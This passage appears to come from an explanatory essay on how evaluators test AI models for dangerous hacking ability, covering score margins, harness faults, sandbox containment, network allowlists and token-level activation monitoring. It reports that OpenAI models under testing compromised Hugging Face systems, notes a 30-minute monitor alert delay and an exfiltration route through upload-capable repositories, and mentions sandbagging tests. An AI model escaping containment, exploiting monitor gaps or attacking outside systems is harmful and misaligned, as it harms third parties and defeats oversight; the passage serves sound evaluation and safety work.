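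To keep that chance below 5%, the evaluators would have to require a score of 14 or fewer, which brings it to about 4%. That is a margin of six tasks, or 15 percentage points, for luck alone. Any allowance for attackers with better harnesses would be added to that margin. With about 80 tasks, a score of 40% would have been low enough to keep the chance below 5%.

The repaired score is uncertain too. For 20 successes out of 40, the usual 95% interval is about 35% to 65%, so the model could be well below the threshold or well above it. The evaluators no longer have grounds for saying that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but they haven't shown that it has it. The developer can either apply the safeguards or pay for a better test.

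A larger test reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for faults. If the evaluators had used 400 tasks with the same fault rate, the model would have solved about 160, giving a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 45%. Repairs would have raised the score to 50%, which is outside that interval, so the larger sample would have made the evaluators more confident in a wrong answer. Repeating the same 40 tasks reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but doesn't reduce the sampling error from the choice of tasks.

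The evaluators can stop here, since the other checks are meant to detect ability the test missed and the below-threshold finding has already failed. They would need those checks if the model had scored much lower. Suppose it had solved nine tasks at first and two more after repairs, for a total of 11. A model that can solve half of all such tasks would score that low in only about 0.3% of tests, so the low score would be unlikely to be due to chance, but a limited harness could still explain it.

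Suppose the model solves one more task with a second harness and another with four times the budget, and doubling the budget twice more adds nothing. The total is 13, within the limit of 14. Counting a task as solved if the model solves it in any setup inflates the score somewhat, which makes the low total more convincing. If an outside team using its own tools also fails to get past 14, the evaluators can reasonably conclude that the model is below the threshold when used by attackers no better equipped than that team.

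### The conflict with containment

Many of these checks make a test more dangerous. A model with more tools, more time and a network connection is less likely to fail for irrelevant reasons, but it also has more ways to cause harm outside the test. Evaluators often turn off the model's safeguards as well. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing such tests compromised systems at Hugging Face, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

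Harness friction can contribute to that kind of underestimate. If evaluators choose the level of isolation based on a model's last score, and a faulty harness lowered that score, they may put a capable model in a weak sandbox. The danger is greatest when they repair the harness, because the model can then use abilities that the faults had blocked. Evaluators should therefore design the containment for the strongest performance they consider plausible and strengthen it before they improve the tools.

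The checks differ in how much risk they add. Running a reference solution involves no model, and counting errors or reading transcripts uses only finished runs. A positive control requires running a stronger model in the sandbox, possibly one the isolation was not designed to hold. A larger budget gives a model more time to find a weakness in the sandbox. Bringing in an outside team adds a second site with its own security and gives more people access to a model without safeguards. Evaluators therefore have a safety reason, as well as a financial one, to finish the least expensive checks first.

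Several measures reduce friction without giving the model full internet access. Evaluators can install a wide range of security tools in advance and keep a local copy of the public package repositories inside the sandbox. They can use a pilot run to learn what the model tries to download. If some tasks need outside resources, evaluators can permit a short list of sites, as CAISI does, and block the rest at the network level, where the model's commands can't undo the block. CAISI notes that Inspect supports this.

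Each permitted site is still a connection to the outside. For example, a package repository that accepts uploads could let a model send information out as well as bring software in. A read-only local copy avoids this, but it will sometimes lack a package or contain an old version. Evaluators then have to treat any resulting failure as friction.

Monitoring allows evaluators to give the model more freedom. OpenAI's new system uses classifiers that examine the model's internal activity at every token, and it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin reports that the system adds roughly 20% to computing costs. Since 7 August, OpenAI has applied it whenever Astra uses tools, which would include hacking tests. A 30-minute delay may be acceptable in a well-isolated sandbox, but a model with an open connection could do considerable damage in that time. Monitoring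 therefore works better as a supplement to isolation than as a replacement.

Monitoring can also add friction. If an alert stops a run that was following the rules of the task, evaluators should record the run as interrupted and repeat it rather than count it as a failure. The alert may also be evidence of capability, since a model that attacks the wrong system has shown some skill even if it never finds the flag.

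When evaluators can't make a realistic setup safe, they should limit the finding to what they tested, for instance by stating that the model was below the threshold without internet access. An attacker will have that access, so the finding needs a wider margin or evidence from another source. Widening the margin may be cheaper than building a sandbox secure enough to test the strongest models with everything an attacker would have.

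### How each view would change the list

People who want evaluators to keep repairing and strengthening the setup would use the whole list and repeat parts of it several times. After each round of repairs, they would read the new failures, fix the problems they found and retest until the remaining failures seemed to come from a real lack of skill. They would also fine-tune the model where an attacker could and keep a separate set of tasks for the final score, as METR's guidelines suggest. In the invented case, they would have rejected 16 of 40 even as a provisional result, because the evaluators had not yet read any failed runs.

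People who prefer a setup fixed in advance would shorten the second half of the list and add a first step that describes the attacker's skill, money and the defences to overcome. They would keep the reference solutions, the error count and the repair of known faults, provided that the evaluators had written down beforehand which faults qualify. They would set the budget at what the described attacker could spend, instead of raising it until scores level off, and would require a second harness only if that attacker would plausibly try one. They would repeat the test when prices or public tools changed enough to make the description outdated.

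This shorter list is reasonable when evaluators know who will have access to the model and can withdraw that access later. It is riskier for a model with downloadable weights.

Sceptics would either add checks to this list or skip most of it. If a developer insisted on a below-threshold finding, sceptics would also demand tests for sandbagging, an outside team more capable than the expected attackers, and new tests after every important advance in harnesses. Alternatively, the developer could run a few early-warning tests and apply the stronger safeguards as soon as the model passed them or experts could no longer rule out the dangerous ability.

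Using an early-warning test saves most of the work of testing. But a faulty harness can also keep a model from passing that test, so the developer still has to run the reference solutions, look at the errors and read some of the failed attempts.
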